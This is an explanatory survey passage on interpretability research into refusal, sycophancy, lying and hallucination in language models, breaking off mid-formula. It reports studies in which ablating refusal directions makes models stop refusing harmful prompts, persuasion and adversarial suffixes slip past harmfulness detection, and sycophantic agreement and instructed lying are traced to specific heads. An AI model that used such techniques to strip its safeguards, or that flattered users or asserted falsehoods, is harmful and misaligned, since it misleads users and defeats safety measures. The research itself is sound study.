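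Zhao and colleagues devised a task in which harmfulness and refusal lead to different words. After an instruction such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", they asked the model whether the instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for this harmless instruction is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. These different effects are better evidence of two representations than a low cosine similarity, because nearly perpendicular vectors can still affect the same later computation.

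Compliance can therefore arise in two ways, much like the two accounts of sycophancy. The model may fail to represent the request as harmful, or it may represent it as harmful and still not refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested how common the second case is by using the harmfulness signal as a detector. It flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. In Llama 2, it flagged 41.6% of the prompts that used persuasion, compared with 100% of those that used adversarial suffixes or templates. This suggests that persuasion more often changes whether the model represents the request as harmful.

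### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. In Gemma, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals over missing information or abilities formed another.

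Joad and colleagues then steered each model along each direction. Half of their 200 test prompts were harmful and half were benign, and the unmodified model refused 50% of each group. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Some made it stress that it isn't human, some made it briefly express confusion, and others made it give moral judgements or disclaimers. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions have the same effect on whether the model refuses and differ mainly in the style of refusal.

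The direction for incomplete requests is an exception to this conclusion in Joad and colleagues' own data, since it left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%, almost the same as without steering. The other results are also less informative than they look, because two directions can't be distinguished when both make the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tested weaker steering and report the same trade-off, with the non-safety directions reaching saturation somewhat more gradually.

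Ablation separated the categories better. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each model originally refused and stopped refusing after the ablation.

| Direction removed | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

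The mixture probably works better because averaging cancels what is specific to each category. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part and a category-specific part of equal length, and all these parts are at right angles to one another. Any two directions would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Removing one direction would leave half of the shared part, while removing the average of 11 would leave about 8%. This would also explain why Arditi's direction was so effective, since it came from harmful instructions drawn from four datasets.

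But the low figures for core safety refusals are hard to reconcile with another statement by Joad and colleagues, that removing this direction made refusals collapse on the safety categories and left refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 on the others. They also say that they use these interventions to test whether the directions are relevant, not to establish that they causally mediate refusal. The paper's best-supported finding is that refusal has a shared component as well as components specific to certain kinds of request. The single direction is an approximation that works best for the kind of prompts used to extract it.

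### Persona vectors

The same subtraction works for broader traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to invent facts (hallucination) and a trait labelled "evil". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure. A strong language model receives the name and description of a trait and writes pairs of system prompts, one that should bring out the trait and one that should suppress it. The experimenter collects answers under both, subtracts the average activations, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Anthropic's test models included Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to The Decoder.

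According to the textbook, the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait. Measuring the projection doesn't change the model's behaviour, so it can't push the model into an unnatural state. But prediction is weaker evidence than intervention, since an activation could track a trait without contributing to it. *Persona vectors* uses the vectors both to monitor a trait and to control it, and researchers also use them to rank training data.

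The procedure needs only a description of a trait, so it extends easily to new ones. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits, including "sycophantic", "hallucinating" and "humorous", with 40 test questions for each. But the subtraction returns a vector for any two sets of answers, so finding a "sycophantic" vector is no evidence that the model represents sycophancy as one thing.

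The prompts also determine which version of the trait the vector represents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) labelled the answers used to extract two of these vectors and found that emotional validation was rare among the sycophantic ones, partly because of what the prompts elicited. The resulting vector might therefore be of little use for studying a model that comforts an upset user by endorsing whatever they believe. The vectors also changed throughout pretraining, most of all early on, and the changes corresponded to different versions of the persona, with indirect sycophancy declining steadily.

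The hallucination vector is the closest counterpart for misinformation, but it was extracted from invented answers and may not affect a model that repeats a user's error or lies when instructed to.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether different sycophantic behaviours share a direction. They call it sycophantic agreement when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model repeats it, and genuine agreement when the user says 6 and the model agrees. Flattery such as "You are brilliant" counts as sycophantic praise whether or not the answer is right. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, keeping only questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a wrong answer could not come from ignorance.

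In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every layer. The early layers seem to represent only that the answer agrees with the user, and the distinction between correct and incorrect agreement appears later.

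Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered along each direction and measured all three behaviours. Averaged over layers, steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points in Qwen3-30B, while the most affected other behaviour changed by 1.0. These changes were 10.4 and 1.5 points in Qwen3-4B, and 7.1 and 0.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Praise separated less cleanly in the Llama model, where steering changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9. Selectivity also varied by layer. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 11% and 63% of layers met their standard, which required an effect of at least 3 points and at least three times the largest side effect.

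These results are evidence against a single mechanism for everything that people call sycophancy, but they have two limitations. First, sycophantic agreement in these experiments always ends in a false statement and genuine agreement in a true one, so the difference between their directions may partly represent truth. The same problem arose with Pandey's heads, and Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the relation to honesty remains open. Second, the filter left almost no sycophantic agreement in the unmodified model, so steering mostly created the behaviour. The experiments therefore don't show whether sycophancy that occurs without steering uses the same direction.

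They came closer to answering it with TruthfulQA questions that included a user's guess, and they kept the questions the model couldn't answer. Before steering, 49.8% of answers agreed with misinformation from the user. Steering was still selective, but less so, with a targeted effect 4.5 times the largest side effect for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 times for genuine agreement.

On a benchmark of longer conversations, in which a user presses a false assumption over five turns, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for genuine agreement. Both changes are small, and the two directions had similar effects on how often the model switched sides (0.14 and 0.10 more reversals). The separation between the directions is therefore much less convincing on this benchmark than in arithmetic.

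Earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one vector even if these behaviours are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a vector computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so steering with it changes all of them. The mixed refusal direction appears to work for a similar reason. A developer who subtracts a mixed sycophancy vector may reduce flattery and false agreement together, but may also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right.

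### Separable modes that the model hardly needs

*Gotta Catch them all* instead divides sycophancy by apparent motive into agreeing to keep a relationship friendly (passive affiliative), to seek approval (strategic ingratiation) or to avoid conflict (defensive conflict-avoidant). The experimenters described 948 situations with social pressure to Gemma-2-9B, such as a manager who praises a flawed project and asks for feedback. In each situation, a system prompt told the model to play a character with one of these motives or a neutral character. They then subtracted the neutral run's activations from those of the other three runs, which removed the situation's contribution.

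A simple linear classifier, or probe, identified the mode from these activations with 100% accuracy from layer 14 onward. GPT-4o-mini, reading only the answers, identified the right character in 57.8% of cases. Guessing would have given 20%, since it had five options, including the neutral character and one written to resist sycophancy. It recognised approval-seeking answers fairly easily, and conflict-avoiding answers were the only ones it identified at chance level. These results weaken the claim in the paper's abstract that the modes produce very similar text, for which it cites the 57.8% figure.

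The probe may have reached perfect accuracy by detecting the character description, which was the same in every run of a mode. The experimenters therefore also tested situations that induced each mode by pressure alone, without a character description, and the probes reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Probes trained with character descriptions reached only 81.7% on these situations, at layer 22, after a correction for the average difference between the two set-ups. Some of the structure therefore doesn't depend on the descriptions, though it might still reflect regularities in the wording of the situations, as the experimenters acknowledge.

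The next experiment asked whether the model uses these representations. For sufficiency, the experimenters took the eight main directions of each mode, added them to neutral runs and measured how much of the change in behaviour they recovered. For necessity, they removed a mode's directions from runs in which the model was playing the character and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved:

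necessity = (D_ablated − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. D_random is the divergence after removing random directions, and D_layer is the divergence after erasing the layer's whole output.

| Mode | Recognised by the judge | Sufficiency | Highest necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 48.6% | 0.86 | 0.063 |
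| Approval-seeking | 72.0% | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Conflict-avoiding | 18.7% | 0.40 | 0.012 |

Adding the approval-seeking directions to a neutral run reproduced nearly all of the approval-seeking behaviour, but removing them from an approval-seeking run changed almost nothing. This resembles the invented circuit C, which had high faithfulness and low necessity. *Gotta Catch them all* attributes the pattern to redundancy, because the same information is also present elsewhere in the activations.

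The gap between the two columns is probably smaller than it looks, because they use different scales. Sufficiency is a share of the change in behaviour, while necessity is a share of the damage from ablating an entire layer, which would make most single interventions look minor. The ablation was also limited to one layer and the last token, so later layers could still access the character description at earlier positions. Arditi and colleagues erased their refusal direction at every layer and token position. The refusal direction may therefore seem necessary, and the sycophancy directions unnecessary, as much because the ablations differed in scope as because the behaviours differ.

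The paper also contradicts itself on whether the modes have separate circuits. Its abstract says that they "rely on distinct attention circuitry", but its detailed findings describe a largely shared set of attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warmth mode than for the other two modes, and none was specific to either of the other two. Ablating the most important warmth heads together accounted for less than 5% of the layer's effect. The detailed findings are more reliable than the abstract, and they mean that modes with clearly different representations can use mostly the same components.

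The three modes also share a main sycophancy direction and differ in smaller components, whereas the directions for agreement and praise were nearly at right angles. The number of kinds of sycophancy a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how they divide it at the start, and neither study gives a definitive list of mechanisms.

### Control without a known mechanism

Steering can succeed without revealing how the model normally produces a behaviour, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* illustrates for sycophancy. The paper reports that vectors for playing a role, computed as the difference between the model in that role and the model as its default assistant, work about as well as a vector built from sycophancy examples. A vector for a critical role may make a model contradict mistaken users by outweighing whatever produced the agreement, so its success doesn't show that the model had agreed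 with them because it lacked that role.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) hypothesizes that persona vectors are "gateway features", single directions that give access to many circuits already in the weights. The "evil" direction would select among later computations that produce hostile answers, rather than compute those answers itself. Steering should therefore fail if it is applied after the model has made that selection. The hypothesis is untested in this form, but it explains how one vector could change thousands of different answers. If it is correct, finding the vector leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

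Direction experiments locate a behaviour to some extent. Zhao and colleagues identified the tokens at which harmfulness and refusal appear, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found the approximate layer from which steering separates true from false agreement. The experiments don't show which components write the vector and which ones read it. Finding those components requires tracing edges. A direction makes the tracing easier because the experimenter can score each component by how much it adds to a single measurable quantity, instead of judging whole answers.

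## Experiments that silence attention heads and neurons

Experimenters can also start from a model's components. They usually rank its attention heads or neurons by how they respond to prompts that bring out the behaviour, then silence the top ones and see what the model does. Silencing a component means setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Unlike steering, this method identifies particular parts of the model, but it treats each part as a whole and usually ignores the connections between them.

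### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey asked whether the same attention heads respond to false statements and to a user's false beliefs. In the sycophancy task, the user stated a right or wrong answer to a trivia question. In the other task, the model judged whether a right or wrong answer to a different question was true. Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", using "lying" for any internal signal that separates false statements from true ones, although the task doesn't require the model to lie.

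For each head, Pandey averaged the vector that the head adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, separately for wrong and right answers, and took the length of the difference:

score = ‖mean(output with a wrong answer) − mean(output with a right answer)‖

Suppose a head adds (3, 0) on average when the user is wrong and (0, 4) when the user is right. The difference is (3, −4), so the head scores 5. A high score means the head's output depends strongly on whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the output makes the model more or less likely to agree.

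Pandey then compared the top √N heads on each of the two tasks, where N is the number of heads in the model. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, so each list had 15, and 13 heads were on both, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models from five companies, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% in Microsoft's Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. The overlap seems to depend on judging correctness. When Pandey replaced Gemma-2-2B's true-or-false task with another factual task, the lists still shared 13 of 15 heads if the new task required judging correctness, but only 5 if it didn't.

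A head whose output changes a lot may still have little effect on the answer, so Pandey repeated the ranking in three of the smaller models by patching each head and measuring how the answer shifted. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the first method had found 21 of 32 in common. An overlap of 3 is still more than expected by chance, but the drop suggests that in at least one model the shared heads are mostly not the ones with the largest effects.

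Pandey also tested instructed lying, in which the prompt tells the model to assert a wrong answer. Five of the seven models shared 40% or less of their top heads between this task and sycophancy, and the range across all seven was 25% to 74%. The overlap is well above chance in every model, but too small to support the claim that the same set of heads is responsible for all three tasks.

### Edges and opinions

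Pandey patched individual edges, which run from one head to another or from a head straight to the output, to test whether the shared heads are also connected in the same way. In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of 275 edges on sycophancy and on factual lying had a correlation of 0.993. When instructed lying was included, the correlations over 216 edges were between 0.973 and 0.996, and they were similar in Phi-4. In Phi-4, edges from shared heads restored 90–102% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, while the other edges restored almost nothing.

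These are the strongest results in the paper, because they make it unlikely that the overlap is an accident of the ranking method. However, a few very strong edges can produce a high correlation even if the weaker ones don't match. Pandey also left out edges to and from the MLP layers, and in the 70-billion-parameter model was able to test only the edges from heads to the output.

The next test used contested opinions with no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In five models, some of the top heads for sycophancy and factual lying were also top heads for agreeing with opinions (4 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 29 in Llama-3.3-70B). But the direction for opinions was nearly at right angles to the direction for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity between -0.14 and 0.14. The top heads' outputs for sycophancy and factual lying were more alike, with an average similarity of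 0.43 to 0.81, depending on the model.

Silencing the heads common to all three tasks lowered agreement with opinions by 6.5 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B, slightly strengthened the tendency to agree in Gemma-2-2B, and had no clear effect in the other two models tested. Pandey therefore doesn't claim that the heads have a consistent role in opinions. This is an example of one head writing different things for different tasks, so a list of heads doesn't identify a mechanism unless it also specifies what they write.

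### Behaviour that changes while the heads persist

If these heads determined how sycophantic a model is, training that reduces sycophancy should change them. Pandey first compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta made from the same base model with updated post-training. Agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of top heads shared between sycophancy and factual lying fell only from 57 to 51 of 72. Erasing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

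Pandey concludes that the new training masked the circuit without removing it. But even with the direction erased, the newer model agreed only about 30% of the time, less than the older model did without intervention, so the training must have changed something else too. The head counts compare two tasks within one model, so they don't show that the 51 heads in the newer model are the same as those in the older one.

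Sycophancy can also rise without much change in the overlap. Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks was almost the same (0.846 in Mistral-7B and 0.848 in Zephyr-7B).

Pandey then ran a controlled version by training two models against sycophancy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. The 1,000 pairs included users who were right, so that the model couldn't simply learn to disagree. As a control, Pandey trained the same models on the same prompts with the preferred answer chosen at random. The training against sycophancy reduced it from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B.

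To check whether the internal signal had changed, Pandey trained a probe to recognise mistaken users and applied it to false statements. The probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random false statement above a random true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma, both within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The signal therefore survived, but the training only added small adjustments to parts of the attention layers, and heavier training might affect it more.

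These results count against the idea that the shared heads are the sycophancy circuit. If sycophancy can fall by 93% while the heads and their signal stay much the same, the difference between a sycophantic model and a less sycophantic one must lie mostly outside them.

### Is this a circuit for sycophancy?

Silencing a circuit that produces sycophancy should make the model less sycophantic. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads instead raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, so the model doesn't need these heads to be sycophantic. This suggests that the heads carry a signal that the user is wrong, which normally helps the model disagree. If so, they belong to a circuit for correcting users. Pandey's conclusion that the heads which detect a false statement also "drive agreement with it" doesn't follow from this experiment.

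The words associated with the shared direction support this reading. In Gemma, the end of the direction that corresponds to an error raises the scores of words such as "neither" and "none", and the opposite end raises words such as "yup" and "agreed". The heads could therefore be carrying a judgment already close to the model's answer. They also attend to the same tokens whether the user is right or wrong, so an earlier part of the model must detect the error and make that information available at those tokens for the heads to pass on.

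Two other experiments don't fit the idea that the heads resist users. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user in the test, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points, the opposite of what happened in Gemma. Pandey also silenced every head in a model and then restored the shared ones in order of importance. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads was enough to bring agreement back to its normal level of about 32%, and agreement peaked at 58%. In Phi-4, which normally agreed with 1% of mistaken users, restoring one head raised agreement to 41%.

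The restoration results are hard to interpret because a model with almost all of its heads silenced can barely combine information from different words, so its "yes" isn't necessarily agreement with the user. A fairer test would also include users who are right, since a real sycophancy mechanism shouldn't make the model say "yes" to everyone. The Qwen result is harder to dismiss. It may mean that the same signal makes some models disagree and others agree, depending on what later layers do with it. If so, nobody can predict the effect of these heads without knowing how those layers use the signal.

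The shared heads also account for only part of the behaviour. Pandey silenced 16 MLP layers in Qwen2.5-72B one at a time. Silencing some of the late layers greatly changed the balance between agreeing and disagreeing but had little effect on the shared heads' output, so these layers must influence the answer by some means other than those heads.

The shared heads were not necessary for agreement in Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the outputs of all 57 with averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. But erasing the direction in the same model had a clear effect, probably because many other components produce the same signal. We would expect these results if a broad computation produces the direction.

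The evidence supports the "registered" part of Pandey's "registered-but-overridden" account fairly well, at least for simple trivia, but the evidence for the "overridden" part is weaker. Pandey read off a provisional answer at each layer of Gemma-2-2B and compared the trials where the model resisted the user with those where it gave in. The gap between them peaked in layer 19 of 26, and less than half of it remained at the end, which suggests that late layers weaken a correct verdict. Mistral-7B had a similar peak, but Llama-3.1-70B had none. Pandey did not identify the components that do the overriding in any of these models.

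### Heads that carry the user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* comes closer to finding them by comparing a prompt that contains a wrong opinion with the same prompt without one, whereas Pandey compared wrong opinions with right ones. It uses multiple-choice questions, mostly from science and medicine, and keeps those that the model answers correctly without an opinion but gets wrong after the user says, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

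A third prompt helps separate the effect of the opinion from that of a change in the answer. Suppose the correct answer is (D) helium, and the user claims it is (B) hydrogen. The third prompt omits the opinion and swaps the labels, so that helium becomes (B). The model changes its answer from D to B with either prompt, in the first case because of the user's claim and in the second because B is now correct. A component that matters in both cases probably helps retrieve answers in general, while one that matters only in the first is related to the opinion.

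The researchers copied the last token's activations from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to undo the user's influence around layer 12, but undid the effect of swapped labels only from layer 17 onward. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

Patching single heads revealed an early group and a late group. The late heads had similar effects in both cases (correlation 0.85), so they seem to retrieve whichever answer the model will give. The early heads mattered mainly when the user stated an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four of these "opinion heads" with their outputs from the plain run reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Because the plain run never gives the sycophantic answer, this is a necessity of 86.5%. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B,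 replacing the outputs of ten heads reduced the share to 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

Setting the heads to zero is a cruder intervention because it also removes everything else they do. Even so, zeroing a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy under pressure by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. Unlike in Gemma-2-2B, the effect is in the direction expected of a sycophancy circuit.

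To find out what the heads carry, the researchers also took an opinion head's output on one question and inserted it into an unrelated question. If the head carried the wrong answer itself, that answer should have become much more likely. The increase was only about a fifth as large as with an answer-retrieval head. They conclude that an opinion head mostly carries a pointer to the option the user prefers, which later heads then look up. It doesn't matter much how the user identifies the option. Eight of the ten top heads were the same when the user described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element" without naming it, when the questions were free-form, and when the user stated the opinion in a second turn.

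Like researchers' explanations of narrow tasks, this one assigns a step to each group of heads and predicts what will happen when an experimenter moves their outputs. However, the researchers did not trace the edges between the two groups, and their main tests show more clearly that the opinion heads are necessary than that they are sufficient. These heads may also carry correct opinions, so silencing them could make a model ignore a user who is right.

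The explanation also applies only when users propose an answer. When the user just said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of Llama's top ten heads were the same as before. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Gemma-2-9B changed its answer so rarely under this pressure that only 12 examples were usable, too few to analyse. Agreement with false claims therefore seems to involve at least two mechanisms, one for users who propose an answer and another for those who only express doubt.

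Training affects these heads differently from Pandey's. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads, but the average effect of these heads more than doubled in the chat version, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 is a complete return to the original answer. The late answer heads barely changed. Amplified opinion heads could help explain how post-training increases sycophancy while leaving the error signal intact.

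### Heads that respond to pushback

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the "are you sure?" case in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked TruthfulQA questions, challenged the answers, and trained probes to distinguish conversations in which the model abandoned a correct answer from those in which it kept it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6% accuracy and a probe on the MLP layers reached 97.3%. Probes on attention heads were highly accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers. The labelled conversations included replies such as "You are absolutely correct to question me!", so the probes may partly have detected the wording models use when they back down.

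Genadi and colleagues then used the probes' directions to steer the activations away from sycophancy. The table gives the accuracy of the model's second answer, after the challenge.

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Steering MLP layers | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Steering the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |
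| Steering selected heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Random direction in heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |

The MLP probes were very accurate, but steering along their directions hardly helped, so a component can contain information about a behaviour without offering a good way to control it. Steering the attention heads worked best in both models, though in Llama it beat a simple instruction by only about one point.

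The intervention reduced the share of correct answers that Llama abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, but reduced Gemma's share only from 40.7% to 34.4%. Gemma's second answers improved by 11 points overall. The reported rates imply that more than half of this gain came from questions it had initially got wrong, so the intervention did more than stop Gemma from abandoning correct answers.

Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between their sycophancy direction and known truthfulness directions, and they infer that resisting pressure and being accurate depend on related but distinct mechanisms. Pandey attributes this result to differences in prompt format and claims to avoid the problem by using identical templates for both tasks, but elsewhere the same paper describes the templates as structurally distinct. A simpler explanation is that the two studies compared different things. Pandey compared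 cases where the user was wrong with cases where the user was right, whatever the model answered, so it is unsurprising that the resulting direction resembles a truth direction. Genadi and colleagues compared cases where the model gave in with cases where it didn't, all of them after a correct first answer.

Pandey cites two other studies that looked for heads that produce lies on instruction. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) traced instructed lying to 46 heads in five layers of Llama-2-70B. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), intervening on 12 of 1,024 heads reduced lying to the model's ordinary rate of hallucination. These heads help produce the falsehood, so they are better candidates for a lying circuit than heads that only register that a statement is false. Like the opinion heads, they are tied to a narrow version of the behaviour, in this case lying when explicitly told to.

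### Neurons that predict hallucination

Most misinformation from language models does not follow an instruction to lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, studied cases in which the model simply invents an answer, and they looked at MLP neurons instead of heads. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting ignorance. For each neuron, they measured its share of the MLP layer's output while the model was writing the words of the answer:

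contribution = ‖what the neuron adds to the output‖ / ‖the layer's total output‖

They then trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was false, using a method that gives most neurons a weight of exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", make up 0.001% to 0.035% of a model's neurons. On new trivia questions, the H-Neuron classifiers were right 70–84% of the time, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and usually on questions about things that don't exist, although in Llama-3.1-8B they did worse than random neurons on questions about nonexistent things (43.1% against 50.6%).

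Gao and colleagues multiplied these neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and ran four tests: questions with a false premise, questions with misleading information in the prompt, the "are you sure?" challenge, and harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past a model's safeguards. On all four, the models generally became more compliant as the factor increased. They propose that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a general tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is false or unsafe. The same tendency would then lead a model to invent an answer, give in to a user, or explain how to build a weapon.

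If this were correct, harmful compliance, sycophancy and misinformation would share a very small mechanism. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for detection but describe no such control for the scaling tests. Tripling the activity of almost any group of neurons might damage a model enough to make it abandon correct answers. They suspect that strong scaling pushes the model into unusual states, since compliance sometimes dropped at intermediate factors. In Gemma-3-4B, sycophancy rose and then fell as the factor increased.

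The tests are also imperfect measures of one tendency. In the test with misleading information, the model is asked to answer from the text provided, so a model that relies on the text is arguably just following instructions. The original search compared questions the model always got right with questions it always got wrong, so it also compared familiar topics with obscure ones. Some H-Neurons may respond to obscure topics and have nothing to do with pleasing the user.

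The best-known neuron study of harmful requests is *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024). According to *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), it reported that intervening on about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety behaviour, and that these neurons overlapped significantly with those for helpfulness but had different patterns of activity. That overlap is compatible with the over-compliance hypothesis, but 5% is more than a hundred times the H-Neurons' share of the model.

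Gao and colleagues also applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the six models. The classifiers still distinguished true from false answers much better than chance. In most of the models, chat training had changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. These results suggest that whatever the neurons respond to arises in pretraining.

### Why the search picks representatives

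The classifier keeps few neurons because it is trained with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the classifier tends to keep one and drop the rest.

Suppose neuron A is a good predictor of false answers, and neuron B is always exactly 95% as active as A. The classifier needs a total signal equal to A's activity. It can reach this in different ways:

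| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of weights) | L2 penalty (sum of squared weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.526 | 0.499 | 1.025 | 0.526 |
| 0 | 1.053 | 1.053 | 1.108 |

All three rows give identical predictions. The L1 penalty is lowest when A gets all the weight, so B gets a weight of zero and doesn't appear on the list. The L2 penalty is lowest when the two share the weight almost equally. If B happened to be slightly more active than A in another sample of questions, the L1 penalty would select B and drop A. Both lists would predict equally well, but a reader would conclude from the first that A was responsible and from the second that B was.

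Cavus and colleagues tested whether this happens with H-Neurons. They repeated the search in two related models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, using trivia, biomedical and web-search questions. Their stricter version selected only 2 to 10 of 348,160 neurons at a time. These neurons were still good detectors on two of the three question sets. In Gemma 3, their AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.811 on trivia, but only 0.628 on web-search questions.

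The selection of particular neurons was much less reliable than the detection. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 across the three question sets, 19 correlated above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled data, two runs shared on average 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either. When they switched to an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons remained among the top-ranked ones, and none did for the web-search questions.

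The question sets also produced different lists of neurons. The trivia and biomedical lists shared four neurons and the trivia and web-search lists shared one, which is far more than chance given the size of the model. The biomedical and web-search lists shared none, yet a classifier trained on web-search questions reached an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical ones, so the two lists can evidently pick up much of the same signal. Cavus and colleagues conclude that each list is a sample from a larger group of correlated neurons, which fits the view that single neurons are the wrong units for describing such behaviour.

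Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. Silencing nine H-Neurons in Gemma 3 lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and silencing seven in MedGemma lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. They regard this as confirmation that the neurons as a group have a causal effect. Both changes were statistically significant, but the test compared the silenced model with the intact one, not with a model in which random neurons had been silenced. Silencing random neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy to 48.2%, only one point above the result for the H-Neurons.

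The direction of the effect is also ambiguous. If the over-compliance hypothesis is right, silencing these neurons should make a model more willing to say it doesn't know. Cavus and colleagues counted such refusals as incorrect, so the lower accuracy could reflect greater caution. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy in both models, which looks more like slight general damage. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they name that check as the most important follow-up.

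The re-test did not cover sycophancy or harmful requests, so the claim that H-Neurons link all three behaviours remains untested outside the original paper. If the L1 penalty selects only representatives of a larger group of correlated neurons, a better test would scale the whole group and compare it with other correlated groups of the same size. It should also measure each behaviour separately, because the head experiments make a single mechanism less likely. Even within sycophancy, stating a wrong answer and asking "are you sure?" engaged mostly different heads in Llama-3.1-8B, although both made the model abandon a correct answer.

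## Circuits traced connection by connection for refusal and sycophancy

Researchers have to score edges as well as heads and neurons to trace the whole route from a user's message to a refusal. They usually use edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced.

### How EAP-IG finds a circuit

The experimenter needs a clean run, a corrupted run and a target, the number that stands for the behaviour. The edge from component u to component v then gets the score

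score = (u_clean − u_corrupted) · (g₁ + … + g_T) / T

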